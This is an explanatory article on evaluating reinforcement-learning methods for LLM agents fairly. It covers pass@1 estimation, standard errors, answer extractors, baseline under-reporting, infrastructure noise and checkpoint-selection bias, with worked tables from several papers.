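# Comparing reinforcement-learning methods for LLM agents fairly: pass@1, LLM judges and small benchmark gaps

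## What a table of results claims

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a score, called a reward, and the training algorithm uses that reward to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL method here is the rule for updating the model from its rewards. In 2025 and 2026, researchers regularly published new RL methods for agents, which are language models that work on a task over several turns and call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

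The evidence for a new method is usually one table. Each row is a method, each column is a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), and the last column averages the others. The new method is normally in the bottom row and leads by a few points. To judge that lead, a reader needs facts that are mostly missing from the table: how many questions each benchmark has, how many times the researchers ran the test and repeated the training, and how they marked the answers.

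### From rewards to a trained agent

Training starts from an existing language model, such as Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model receives a question, generates some reasoning, and may then write a search query. A program runs the query and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues until it produces a final answer. Papers call this whole attempt a rollout or a trajectory. Each attempt then receives a reward. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the reward is a score for how well the answer overlaps with a reference answer, plus a bonus of 0.1 if a correct attempt used both the search engine and the Python interpreter. An attempt that breaks the required format receives −1. The algorithm uses the rewards to update the model's weights, which the researchers save at some point as a checkpoint. The order of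 the questions and every word the model samples depend on chance. A number called the training seed fixes these random choices, and two training runs that differ only in the seed give different checkpoints.

Most of the methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times, sixteen in Dong and colleagues' experiments, and GRPO measures each attempt against its group:

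advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, and the other six fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed ones, within a limit on the size of each update. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. The scheme suits tasks where a program can check only the finished attempt, as Mao, Dong and Dou (2025) point out in *GPG*. Its weakness for agents is that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the search that found the answer or to one that wasted a turn.

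DAPO keeps GRPO's groups but raises the limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability, and it selects training questions dynamically so that batches remain useful for training. ARPO (Dong and colleagues) measures the model's uncertainty after each tool call and starts extra attempts where that uncertainty jumps. Tree-GRPO, introduced in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025), grows attempts as branches of a tree and compares rewards within and across trees. Each node in a tree is a complete step, consisting of a thought, a tool call and its result.

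### The usual test

After training, the researchers test the checkpoint on the benchmarks. They nearly always report pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a question succeeds, averaged over the benchmark's questions. The simplest estimate is the share of correct answers in one test run, in which the checkpoint answers every question once. Averaging several runs gives a steadier estimate.

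Dong and colleagues describe a protocol that later papers have adopted. They sample answers at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and a top-p of 0.95 restricts the choice to the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Both settings reduce randomness but don't eliminate it, so the same checkpoint can solve a question in one run and miss it in the next.

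Dong and colleagues score four question-answering sets built on Wikipedia with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). If the reference is "Kelly Lee Osbourne" and the agent answers "Kelly Osbourne", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. Exact match, a stricter rule that other papers use, would give 0. They score everything else with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-instruct, makes mistakes of its own.

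Mao and colleagues restate this protocol and say it allows "fair and reproducible comparison across all evaluated tasks". That is true only to the extent that other teams adopt the whole protocol, and many adopt only part of it. *WebShaper* (2025) uses pass@1 with an LLM judge on two web benchmarks. Ji and colleagues use exact match on the Wikipedia sets and F1 on the web ones. A column headed "HotpotQA" can therefore show different metrics in two papers.

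### How many questions there are

The benchmarks are smaller than their reputation suggests, and the subsets that agent papers run are sometimes smaller still.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Questions run | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, AIME25 | problems from a US mathematics competition | 30 each | 3.33 |
| MATH500 | problems drawn from the larger MATH dataset | 500 | 0.20 |
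| Bamboogle | questions that combine several facts | 125 | 0.80 |
| GAIA, text-only subset | real-world tasks for an assistant with tools | 103 | 0.97 |
| WebWalkerQA | questions that require moving through a website | 680, or apparently 200 | 0.15 or 0.50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), sample | expert questions from many disciplines | 500 | 0.20 |

The full *GAIA* (2023) benchmark has 466 questions at three levels of difficulty (146, 245 and 75). Text-only agents cannot attempt all of them, so *WebThinker* (2025) and *WebDancer* (2025) both use 103 questions from the validation set. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that 39, 52 and 12 of these are at levels 1, 2 and 3, so one question at the hardest level is worth 8.3 percentage points. With a 14-billion-parameter model, Dong and colleagues report 16.7 for ARPO and 0.0 for GRPO at that level, a difference of two questions. Their overall GAIA scores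 for the same model, 43.7 and 36.9, correspond to 45 and 38 correct answers.

The 500-question HLE sample also comes from *WebThinker*, which drew it at random because the full test was so large. Dong and colleagues describe WebWalkerQA as having 680 questions, and *WebThinker* and *WebDancer* ran all 680. But the scores Dong and colleagues report for their trained models fit a set of 200, with 45 easy, 84 medium and 71 hard questions. ARPO's scores of 31.1, 42.9 and 31.0 on the three levels correspond to 14 of 45, 36 of 84 and 22 of 71. The total is 72 of 200, which matches the reported overall score of 36.0. Such arithmetic is often the only way to learn how many questions a test used.

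The sizes of the other common test sets are harder to determine. Dong and colleagues reuse the test split of an earlier system, Tool-Star, for mathematics and Wikipedia questions. Every score they report on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, which would fit a sample of 500. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (October 2026) still tests on the web benchmarks GAIA, HLE and WebWalkerQA.

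### One table, ten columns

A good specimen of the genre comes from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*. Their method, RAPO, lets the model continue during training from steps retrieved out of a store of another model's attempts. The main table covers three base models. These are the rows for methods trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the question-answering columns moved to the front:

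| Method | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | WebWalkerQA | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.5 | 40.7 | 19.1 | 43.2 | 13.0 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 78.0 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 46.7 |
| DAPO | 38.9 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.1 | 16.1 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 80.4 | 91.0 | 88.8 | 45.1 |
| GPPO | 42.9 | 40.1 | 21.8 | 46.2 | 22.9 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 76.2 | 91.6 | 87.6 | 47.9 |
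| GiGPO | 39.7 | 38.4 | 21.1 | 45.1 | 21.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 78.4 | 91.6 | 87.6 | 47.4 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6 | 42.3 | 20.2 | 44.0 | 21.0 | 31.0 | 30.0 | 79.2 | 90.1 | 88.5 | 49.1 |
| ARPO | 42.1 | 42.8 | 21.8 | 46.8 | 20.1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 78.8 | 92.2 | 88.8 | 49.3 |
| AEPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 18.8 | 44.2 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 80.4 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 49.6 |
| RAPO | 46.8 | 42.9 | 22.1 | 47.6 | 24.9 | 34.2 | 29.4 | 81.1 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 51.3 |

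GPPO, GiGPO and AEPO are also related to GRPO. GPPO changes how the limit on updates affects the gradient, GiGPO assigns credit to single steps as well as to whole attempts, and AEPO limits the branching that ARPO introduced. 2Wiki is short for 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions, like those in HotpotQA and MuSiQue, require several documents to answer. Zhang and colleagues score the five mathematics columns with an LLM judge and the other five with F1.

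The averages are correctly computed as plain means of ten columns, but they are quite sensitive to single cells. ARPO leads Tree-GRPO by 0.2 points. One AIME question is worth 3.33 points in its column and 0.33 in the average, so one more correct AIME answer would put Tree-GRPO ahead. ARPO leads GRPO by 2.6 points, of which 1.0 comes from three AIME questions (ARPO answered nine correctly to GRPO's seven in one year's set, and nine to eight in the other). DAPO trails GRPO by 1.6 points almost entirely because of 2Wiki; over the other nine columns, the two differ by at most a tenth of a point.

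If answers are marked right or wrong, Tree-GRPO's 31.0 on AIME24 cannot come from a single test run, because one run on 30 questions can score 30.0 or 33.3 but nothing in between. A score that rounds to 31.0 takes at least seven runs (65 correct answers out of 210). RAPO's own AIME scores of 34.2 and 29.4 need at least four and six runs respectively, and its 81.1 on MATH500 needs at least two. All the other AIME scores in these rows could each have come from a single run. Zhang and colleagues name the metric as pass@1 and cite ARPO for it, but they don't report error bars or the number of test runs or training seeds. The 31.0 cannot come from Ji and colleagues either, since they ran no mathematics benchmarks. Most likely, some cells are averages over several runs and others are not, though a different marking protocol could also produce such a number.

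All fifteen mathematics scores for GRPO, DAPO and ARPO in the table match those published by Dong and colleagues to the decimal, and the eight scores for GRPO and Tree-GRPO on the four Wikipedia sets match those of Ji and colleagues. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce all 23 scores exactly, so Zhang and colleagues almost certainly copied them from the earlier papers. The table does not mark which scores were copied. Ji and colleagues reported the eight Wikipedia scores as exact match, but they appear here as F1, which can only be equal or higher on the same answers. ARPO's score on 2Wiki shows how much the set-up matters, since it is 42.8 in this table and 76.1 in the paper that introduced the method.

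If the GRPO row does combine two papers, it describes no single model. One checkpoint did the mathematics and another answered the Wikipedia questions.

### Three ways to read a gap

We can set that difficulty aside and take one comparison at face value. On AIME24, ARPO scores 30.0 and GRPO scores 23.3. A reader may draw at least three different claims from these scores.

The narrowest claim is that this ARPO checkpoint beats this GRPO checkpoint on these 30 problems. Chance still affects the scores because the models sample their answers, but anyone with both checkpoints can settle whether the claim is true by running the test more times.

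A wider claim is that the ARPO checkpoint would also do better on similar problems, such as those from another year's competition. Establishing this requires testing on more problems, not just more runs on the same 30. The table allows a small check, since AIME24 and AIME25 are sets of the same size from the same competition. GiGPO beats GRPO by 6.7 points on AIME24 and loses by 6.7 on AIME25.

The broadest claim is that training with ARPO tends to produce a better model than training with GRPO. Researchers who propose a method want to make this claim. Dong and colleagues write that they aim to validate ARPO "at the algorithmic level", and the choice between methods is what matters to a reader who intends to train a different model. One table gives this claim the least support, because it usually includes only one checkpoint per method, and a different seed would have produced a different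 checkpoint.

The results for Tree-GRPO show that the first claim can be true without establishing the third. Ji and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Tree-GRPO and with GRPO. Tree-GRPO scored higher on all four Wikipedia sets, averaging 37.8 against 36.4, though its lead on Bamboogle was one question. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, also trained Qwen2.5-7B with both methods and scored the same four sets by exact match. In their table GRPO wins on all four, for instance by 46.6 to 41.1 on HotpotQA. They were proposing a third method, so they had no obvious stake in the order of these two. However, they report that Tree-GRPO often crashed when they trained newer Qwen models with it, so their settings may not have suited it. Each table can be accurate about its own checkpoints, but neither shows whether the method, the settings or the seed decided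 the order.

### The standard error

All three claims rest on estimates, and the usual way to express how far an estimate may be off is its standard error: the typical distance between the estimate and the value it estimates. More exactly, it is the standard deviation that the estimate would show if one repeated the whole procedure behind it many times. For an average over n questions, drawn independently from a large pool of similar ones,

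standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the scores on single questions. If each question counts as right or wrong and the share of right answers is p, then s = √(p(1 − p)).

For ARPO's 30.0 on AIME24, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points. An estimate lands within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so the checkpoint's true score on problems of this kind could plausibly be from 13 to 47. The standard error is 1.8 points for ARPO's 78.8 on MATH500 and 4.4 points for Tree-GRPO's 44.0 on Bamboogle, which was scored by exact match in the original paper.

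These figures apply to the second claim because they describe how the score would vary if the questions were drawn again. For the first claim, the questions stay fixed and only the test run is repeated, so the standard error can be much smaller. If a checkpoint always solves the same nine AIME problems and never solves the other 21, every run scores exactly 30.0. The standard error is then zero for a claim about these 30 problems, but 8.4 points for a claim about competition problems in general. If the checkpoint instead had a 30% chance of solving each problem, the standard error of a single run would be 8.4 points for both claims.

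For the third claim, the procedure to repeat includes training, so the standard error must include the variation between checkpoints trained with the same method but different seeds. We can't estimate that variation from a single training run per method.

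## Giving every method the same conditions

More questions and more test runs reduce the standard error, but they do not correct for unequal conditions. If one method had a higher token limit than another, or a better learning rate, it keeps that advantage in every run. The gap between two methods in a table has three parts:

measured gap = effect of the method + effect of unequal conditions + chance

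Repetition reduces only the part of a gap that is due to chance, and the part due to different conditions can be large. In the studies below, changing the conditions moved scores by between 2 and more than 15 points, while the averages in Zhang and colleagues' table span only 6.2 points from the worst method to the best.

### The starting model and the training tasks

Every method should start from the same checkpoint, and a model family's name isn't enough to identify it. "Qwen2.5-7B" may mean the base model, which Alibaba trained only to continue text, or the Instruct version, which it then trained to follow instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a base model's output may not be an attempt to answer at all. Textbooks print wrong answers to explain them, so a plausible continuation of a multiple-choice question is "C" followed by an explanation of why C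 is wrong. RL can improve a base model's score a lot just by teaching it to answer, so a 20-point gain over a base model isn't equivalent to the same gain over an Instruct model.

The starting model may also have seen the test questions before. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 80% of each problem's text and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct final answer for 58% of the truncated problems on MATH500 and for none on the newer AIME25. A small Llama model scored 2.8% on MATH500 and 0% on AIME25. AIME problems are harder and the Llama model is weaker, which explains part of the contrast, but 58% is hard to explain without memorisation.

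Even when two methods start from the same contaminated model, one may benefit more from the contamination because it is better at bringing out remembered answers. Several papers had reported that even random rewards improved Qwen2.5 models on well-known mathematics benchmarks. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), only accurate rewards gave steady gains on problems that could not have leaked. A reader can check whether the methods rank in the same order on a benchmark newer than the model, or with a model from another family.

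A fair comparison gives every method the same training tasks as well as the same starting model. In *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), Li, Cai and colleagues trained agents that work in a command-line terminal, giving every method the same starting checkpoint and pool of tasks. They had first removed the tasks that the starting model solved in all of four attempts or in none, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. In their pilot, 61% of 1,376 groups were of this kind. At that rate, a method with a filtered pool gets about two and a half times as many useful groups from the same number of attempts as a method with an unfiltered pool. A paper that describes the filtering only for its own method has probably not applied it to the others.

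### Rollouts and updates

"The same compute" can mean the same number of attempts, generated tokens, updates or hours, and a method that branches may match another method on one of these but not the rest. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares rules for where to branch. In training, it samples four full attempts at each question, cuts each of them at one point and samples two new continuations from there, which gives twelve attempts. If the cut falls halfway, each continuation requires half the tokens of a full attempt, so the twelve require as many generated tokens as 4 + 8 × ½ = 8 full ones. A GRPO run with twelve separate attempts would generate 50% more tokens, while a run with eight would have fewer attempts to learn from. Either can be a fair comparison if the paper states which quantity it held equal.

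Discarded attempts complicate the count further. Following DAPO, the same procedure generates a group of attempts for each of 32 questions at every step, but keeps only 16 groups for the update. So a method that keeps every group can make the same number of updates with half the attempts.

A difference in budget alone can produce a gap as large as those usually reported between methods. Cutting the tree from twelve attempts per question to four lowered the average over three mathematics benchmarks from 23.3 to 20.0. With the full tree, the best new branching rule beat the best older one by 2.6 points. That lead is easier to interpret than most because the runs share the tree, the data order, the reward and the optimiser, and differ only in where they branch.

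When a method adds a second training signal, the comparison needs a further control. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, and gave some of them an extra loss for predicting what they would observe next. Comparing these agents only with plain GRPO would not show whether the content of the predictions mattered, so Wang also ran placebos, in which the model made the same extra updates towards shuffled or random text. With one training seed, the placebos averaged 78.8% success against 68.6% for the real signal. With another, a single placebo reached 67.9% against 57.9%. Any benefit from the extra updates therefore did not depend on the content of the predictions. A control that used the same compute without any target showed no gain (48.6%), so compute alone doesn't explain the result. Two seeds are too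 few to rank the placebos above the real signal, but the results cast doubt on the usual explanation that such gains come from learning to predict observations.

### Tuning effort

A method's name doesn't specify most of its settings. In one experiment, *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* kept its tree and branching rule but replaced its update rule, which had borrowed several features from DAPO, with standard GRPO. The average fell from 23.3 to 15.2. This 8.1-point difference comes from choices such as how to limit an update and how to average the loss over tokens, and papers may differ on whether these choices are part of GRPO.

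Researchers usually know their own method best and have tried many settings for it. A baseline may get the default values and a single attempt. One sign of this is a trained baseline that scores below the model it started from. These are some of the results that Li and colleagues report on Terminal-Bench 2.0, for two Qwen models and two sets of training tasks, SETA and TMAX (pass@1 in %):

| | 9B, SETA | 9B, TMAX | 27B, SETA | 27B, TMAX |
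|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 15.28 | 14.01 | 25.92 | 23.45 |
| GRPO | 11.09 | 14.91 | 25.09 | 23.82 |
| GiGPO | 11.24 | 12.96 | 16.55 | 15.96 |
| DepGPO (the new method) | 25.24 | 20.45 | 37.75 | 35.06 |

In the first column, DepGPO leads GRPO by 14.2 points, but 4.2 of those points are there because GRPO training made the model worse. GiGPO ends below the starting model's score in all four columns. Anyone who wanted to use these baselines would have noticed the decline and lowered the learning rate or stopped earlier.

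Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, that their method is more stable. GRPO's training reward rises at first and then falls, while DepGPO's holds up. The two methods share all optimisation settings, while the other baselines keep their own. But shared settings can still favour one method, since a learning rate that suits one can be too high for another. On SETA, training also stopped each attempt after 10 turns, while the test allowed 56, and GRPO fell below its starting checkpoint only with SETA. DepGPO had the same mismatch, so the mismatch can't fully explain the result, but it may have hurt GRPO more. A weak baseline also cannot explain why DepGPO beats the starting checkpoint by 6 to 12 points in these columns.

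A fair comparison tries the same number of settings for each method and chooses among them using the same validation questions. Few papers report how many settings were tried. The problem also occurs outside language-model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review of 76 papers that used machine learning to solve differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers had understated how well the standard methods perform.

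### The score before training

The most common baseline is the model before RL, and its score can be reported incorrectly. In May 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, on seven widely shared RL papers. They compared each paper's reported score for the starting model with the score in Qwen's official releases or in a standardised re-evaluation. Most of the papers had substantially under-reported the starting score. In quite a few, the model after RL scored lower than the starting model did when measured correctly.

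One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 28.8. It gave the untrained model's score as about 49%, but the standardised evaluation had found 64.3%, and two other RL papers had reported 63.6% and 64.8%. Measured from 64.3%, the gains would be about 6 points for random rewards and about 14 for correct rewards.

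That recalculation assumes that the trained models' scores would stay the same. A better test set-up might raise them too, and if it added 15 points to every model, the gains would be as large as first reported. Chandak and colleagues could not rule this out, because they compared published scores without re-running any tests. Stoltz and colleagues wrongly describe the essay as an attempted replication. Some of the official scores also come from prompts with worked examples, while some of the RL papers used none. Chandak and colleagues answer that RL should at least beat a few worked examples, which require no training. The essay therefore gives good reason to distrust the size of the reported gains, but it doesn't measure how large the real gains are.

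The suspected causes of a low score for the starting model are the prompt format, the program that extracts the answer, the sampling temperature and the limit on output length. A reader can compare the paper's score for that model with the official one. If the paper's score is 10 points lower, its reported gains probably come partly from making up for problems in the test set-up. These problems distort a comparison less when two RL methods share the same set-up, but they still favour the method that adapts to the prompt faster.

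### Where the model writes its answer

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) re-scored the outputs. In most tests, a program called an answer extractor finds the final answer in the model's text and compares it with the key. Many extractors look first, or only, inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`. If a base model writes "The correct answer is B" and the RL model writes `\boxed{B}`, such a program may mark the base model wrong and the RL model right, even though both gave the same answer.

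Lyu tested released RL models and their base models on the same questions and scored each output twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with a fixed extractor that accepts a stated answer in either place.

format gain = gain according to the public extractor − gain according to the fixed extractor

On 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 30.6 points with a box-only extractor, but by 9.8 points with the fixed extractor on the same outputs. The other 20.8 points were format gain. Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one, so format accounts for 82% of the reported gain (95% interval 77% to 87%).

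The fixed extractor might make errors, so Lyu also had language models read a sample of the responses without access to the answer key or any extractor's output. Based on their readings, the format share was 77%.

The 82% figure has a narrow scope, however. All four RL models come from one project, SimpleRL, which trained them on mathematics, and Lyu tested them on other subjects. The figure covers only comparisons with a clearly positive gain, though it is still 75% when every comparison with a non-zero gain is included. Lyu also supplied the prompts and paired the extractors with the benchmarks, so the figure does not describe any published score. For a 32B model trained with DAPO, whose base model already used the box when the prompt asked for it, the share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%.

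On mathematics, both the base and the RL models boxed nearly all of their readable answers, and extractors that read only boxed answers showed almost no gain from formatting. This seems to conflict with an experiment in *Spurious Rewards*, in which a reward just for producing a box raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 13.8 points on MATH500, about half the gain from correct rewards. The prompt may explain the difference, because Lyu kept the model's default system message, which already includes an instruction to box the answer.

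The choice of extractor can change the reported gain even when nobody intends to favour a model. On the ARC-Challenge outputs, four public extractors gave gains of 30.6, 30.6, 1.0 and −1.8 points. Across all of Lyu's combinations of models, benchmarks and prompts, the median difference between the highest and lowest reported gains was 15 points.

Agent papers that include an untrained model in their results table are exposed to the same effect. Dong and colleagues' reward of −1 for a broken format teaches the trained models, but not the untrained one, to put their answers where the extractor looks for them. Most of the effect should cancel in a comparison between two trained methods. A paper can show this by reporting, for each row of the table, the share of outputs in which the extractor found an answer.

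### Tools, limits and attempts

A search agent's score depends partly on its search engine. An agent that searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia can find only what is in that copy, while one that searches the live web may find newer pages or the benchmark's answers. The number of results per query and the length of each extract also change how much evidence the agent gets. When two papers report very different scores for the same method on the same benchmark, as with ARPO on 2Wiki, the retrieval set-up and the metric are among the first things to compare. Live search results change over time, so researchers should test all methods in the same week or save the results of each query and reuse them.

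Limits on turns and tokens favour models that finish early. Lyu allowed 2,048 new tokens per answer, and nearly all outputs of the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B reached that limit, so its low score is weak evidence of what it could answer. A method that teaches longer reasoning looks better as the limit rises. Reporting the share of attempts that hit a limit for each method makes either effect visible.

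The number of attempts per question also has to match. Tu and colleagues criticise papers that give the trained model more attempts than the base model and count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. The extra attempts can easily change the score by more than the difference between methods. A model that solves every question with probability 0.3 scores 30% with one attempt and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% with five.

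### Hardware

When agents run code, the computer's memory affects their scores. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much. Its engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on their own cluster and noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor time for each task. The cluster guaranteed this amount but killed any task that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's provider let tasks exceed it briefly.

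The engineers then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, the same agent software and the same tasks. Success was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01). Two different things happened on the way:

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the recommended amount to 3 times as much | fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
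| From 3 times as much to no limit | fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | rose by almost 4 points |

Increasing memory to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes, but most of the attempts that no longer crashed failed anyway. Increasing it further made new solutions possible. In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model, and some agents begin by installing a large set of Python packages. With little memory, the installation crashes before they have written any code, while an agent that programs the mathematics directly succeeds. The memory limit therefore determines which style of solution scores well.

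The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software: five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic concludes that leads below 3 points should be treated with scepticism until the configurations are known to match. That threshold is a rule of thumb for leaderboards, where every entry may come from a different machine. If one team tests all its methods on the same cluster, most of the effect cancels out, unless one method has taught the agent to use more resources. During training, a crash can also give a good attempt a reward of zero.

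The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's procedure to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. Infrastructure can also change which problems are included in a score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. A model that scored 70% on 477 problems would score 66.8% on all 500 if it failed the missing ones, so readers should check how many problems each score covers.

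### Which checkpoint to report

A training run produces many checkpoints, and researchers often test them at regular intervals and report the best. This biases the score upward. Each measured score is the checkpoint's true score plus an error, and the highest measured score tends to belong to a checkpoint with a lucky error. In symbols, for measured scores X₁ to Xₘ,

E[max(X₁, …, Xₘ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₘ])

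so the expected value of the best measurement is at least as high as the true score of the best checkpoint, and normally higher. If all m checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the excess is about 0.85 standard errors for three checkpoints, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each AIME problem throughout training, its score on one test run has a standard error of 8.4 points. The best of ten checkpoints will then score about 43% on average, and the best of three about 37%. A table that reports the best of ten for one method and the best of three for another will therefore show a lead of about 6 points on average, even if the methods are equally good. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes both the standard error and this bias smaller. Trying many learning rates and reporting the best test score inflates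 results in the same way.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* is unusual in measuring how much the choice of checkpoint affects the scores. The researchers tested every run at intervals of 20 training steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average over the benchmarks, so they selected and scored checkpoints on the same questions. In an appendix, they recalculated the results of all 24 runs under two other rules. One takes the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, so a single row of results may combine scores from three checkpoints. The other takes every run in a group at the same fixed step. Choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark gave scores 1.98 points higher than using the fixed step for the baselines, and 1.71 points higher for the researchers' own methods.

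They infer that peak selection did not create their lead, since it helped the baselines slightly more. That is right for the large leads in mathematics, which survived under every checkpoint-selection rule, but smaller leads did not. The two new branching rules were 1.1 points apart on one model at their best checkpoints and tied at 21.2 at the fixed step, and on one set of coding results an older rule took first place. The separate peaks also exceeded the single best checkpoint by 0.52 points on average, so the selection rule used in the main table added about 1.3 points over a fixed step. Some of that gain is real, because a run can get worse after its peak.

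The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on separate validation questions, though this may help less than one would hope. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) studied models trained on worked solutions rather than by RL. In the median run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points. But checkpoints chosen by accuracy on about 300 validation examples beat the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points on new questions (interval −0.33 to +0.35), so most of the variation didn't help in picking a better model. Validation probably matters more for RL, where runs can collapse, as GRPO's decline on SETA suggests. If a run is stable, the last checkpoint of a fixed training budget is a reasonable choice, and using it avoids picking a checkpoint that scored well by luck.

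### Baselines copied from other papers

A copied score can differ in all of these conditions at once. Tu and colleagues re-tested released models with one grading program, one family of prompts and the same decoding budget, averaging 32 attempts per problem. For four models of 1.5 billion parameters, the results on AIME24 were:

| Model | Published score | Re-measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | 48.1 | 45.6 |
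| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 31.5 |

In the published scores, Open-RS3 is 3.6 points ahead of DeepScaleR, but under equal conditions it is 7.6 points behind and last of the four. Its published score of 46.7 equals 14 correct answers out of 30, which one lucky run could produce. Tu and colleagues warn that some of the differences they report reflect different metrics as well as different conditions, so the table does not show that anyone inflated a score. Re-testing can also raise a score, as it did for DAPO's 32B model, which rose from 50.0 to 51.6.

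ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, are common tests for agents, and their scores are particularly easy to copy wrongly. An ALFWorld attempt succeeds or fails, but WebShop also gives partial credit between 0 and 1 for how well a purchase matches the request. Papers may report either the average credit or the share of perfect purchases, and the average is always at least as high. Agents also differ in how much history they receive: Wang gives the model the current observation and a short summary of earlier steps, while another team may supply the whole transcript. Two rows labelled GRPO can therefore differ in both the score reported and the history provided.

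Copying a baseline's published score saves compute, and the score may also reflect better tuning, because the people who invented a method had every reason to tune it well and a rival who re-runs it may not. Chen and colleagues' weak result for Tree-GRPO may be an example of poor tuning. But copied scores may have been measured under different conditions. The best option is to re-run each baseline and print the original score beside the new one. If the new score is much lower, researchers should find out why before they claim a lead. If they can't re-run a baseline, they should mark the copied scores and leave them out of the averages and rankings.

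### Fixing the conditions before training starts

Most of these choices are harmless if researchers make them before they see any results. A workable order is:

1. Name the exact starting checkpoint and test it with the complete set-up. If its score is well below the official one, repair the prompt or the extractor first.
2. Fix the training tasks, including any filtering, and set one budget for all methods. Count generated tokens, discarded attempts and updates separately.
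3. Give each method the same number of trial settings, and choose among them on validation questions that are in none of the benchmarks.
4. Write down the prompt, temperature, attempts per question, turn and token limits, and the version of every tool. Save a copy of the search index or of the search results.
5. For agents that run code, record both the guaranteed memory and the limit at which the system kills a task. Test whether a higher limit changes the score.
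6. Choose the checkpoint rule, either the last step of the common budget or the best validation score, with equally many candidates for each method.
7. Run the baselines under these conditions, and stop to investigate if one ends below the starting model.
8. Keep every output. For each row, publish the number of questions and the shares of attempts that hit a limit, crashed or contained no readable answer.

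## Measuring pass@1 with repeated test runs

A checkpoint rarely gets the same score twice, even under identical conditions, because it samples its answers. This rerun noise is the easiest source of error to reduce, because more test runs need no new questions or training.

### Pass@1 as an average of probabilities

Suppose a checkpoint solves question i with probability pᵢ. On a benchmark of N questions,

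pass@1 = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly. The usual practice is one attempt per question, which in effect replaces each pᵢ by 0 or 1. If the checkpoint makes m attempts at each question and succeeds in cᵢ of them, a steadier estimate is

estimated pass@1 = (1/N) Σ cᵢ/m

This equals the mean score of m separate test runs. Both estimates are right on average, but the second has a smaller error. If the attempts are independent,

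standard error from reruns = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / m) / N

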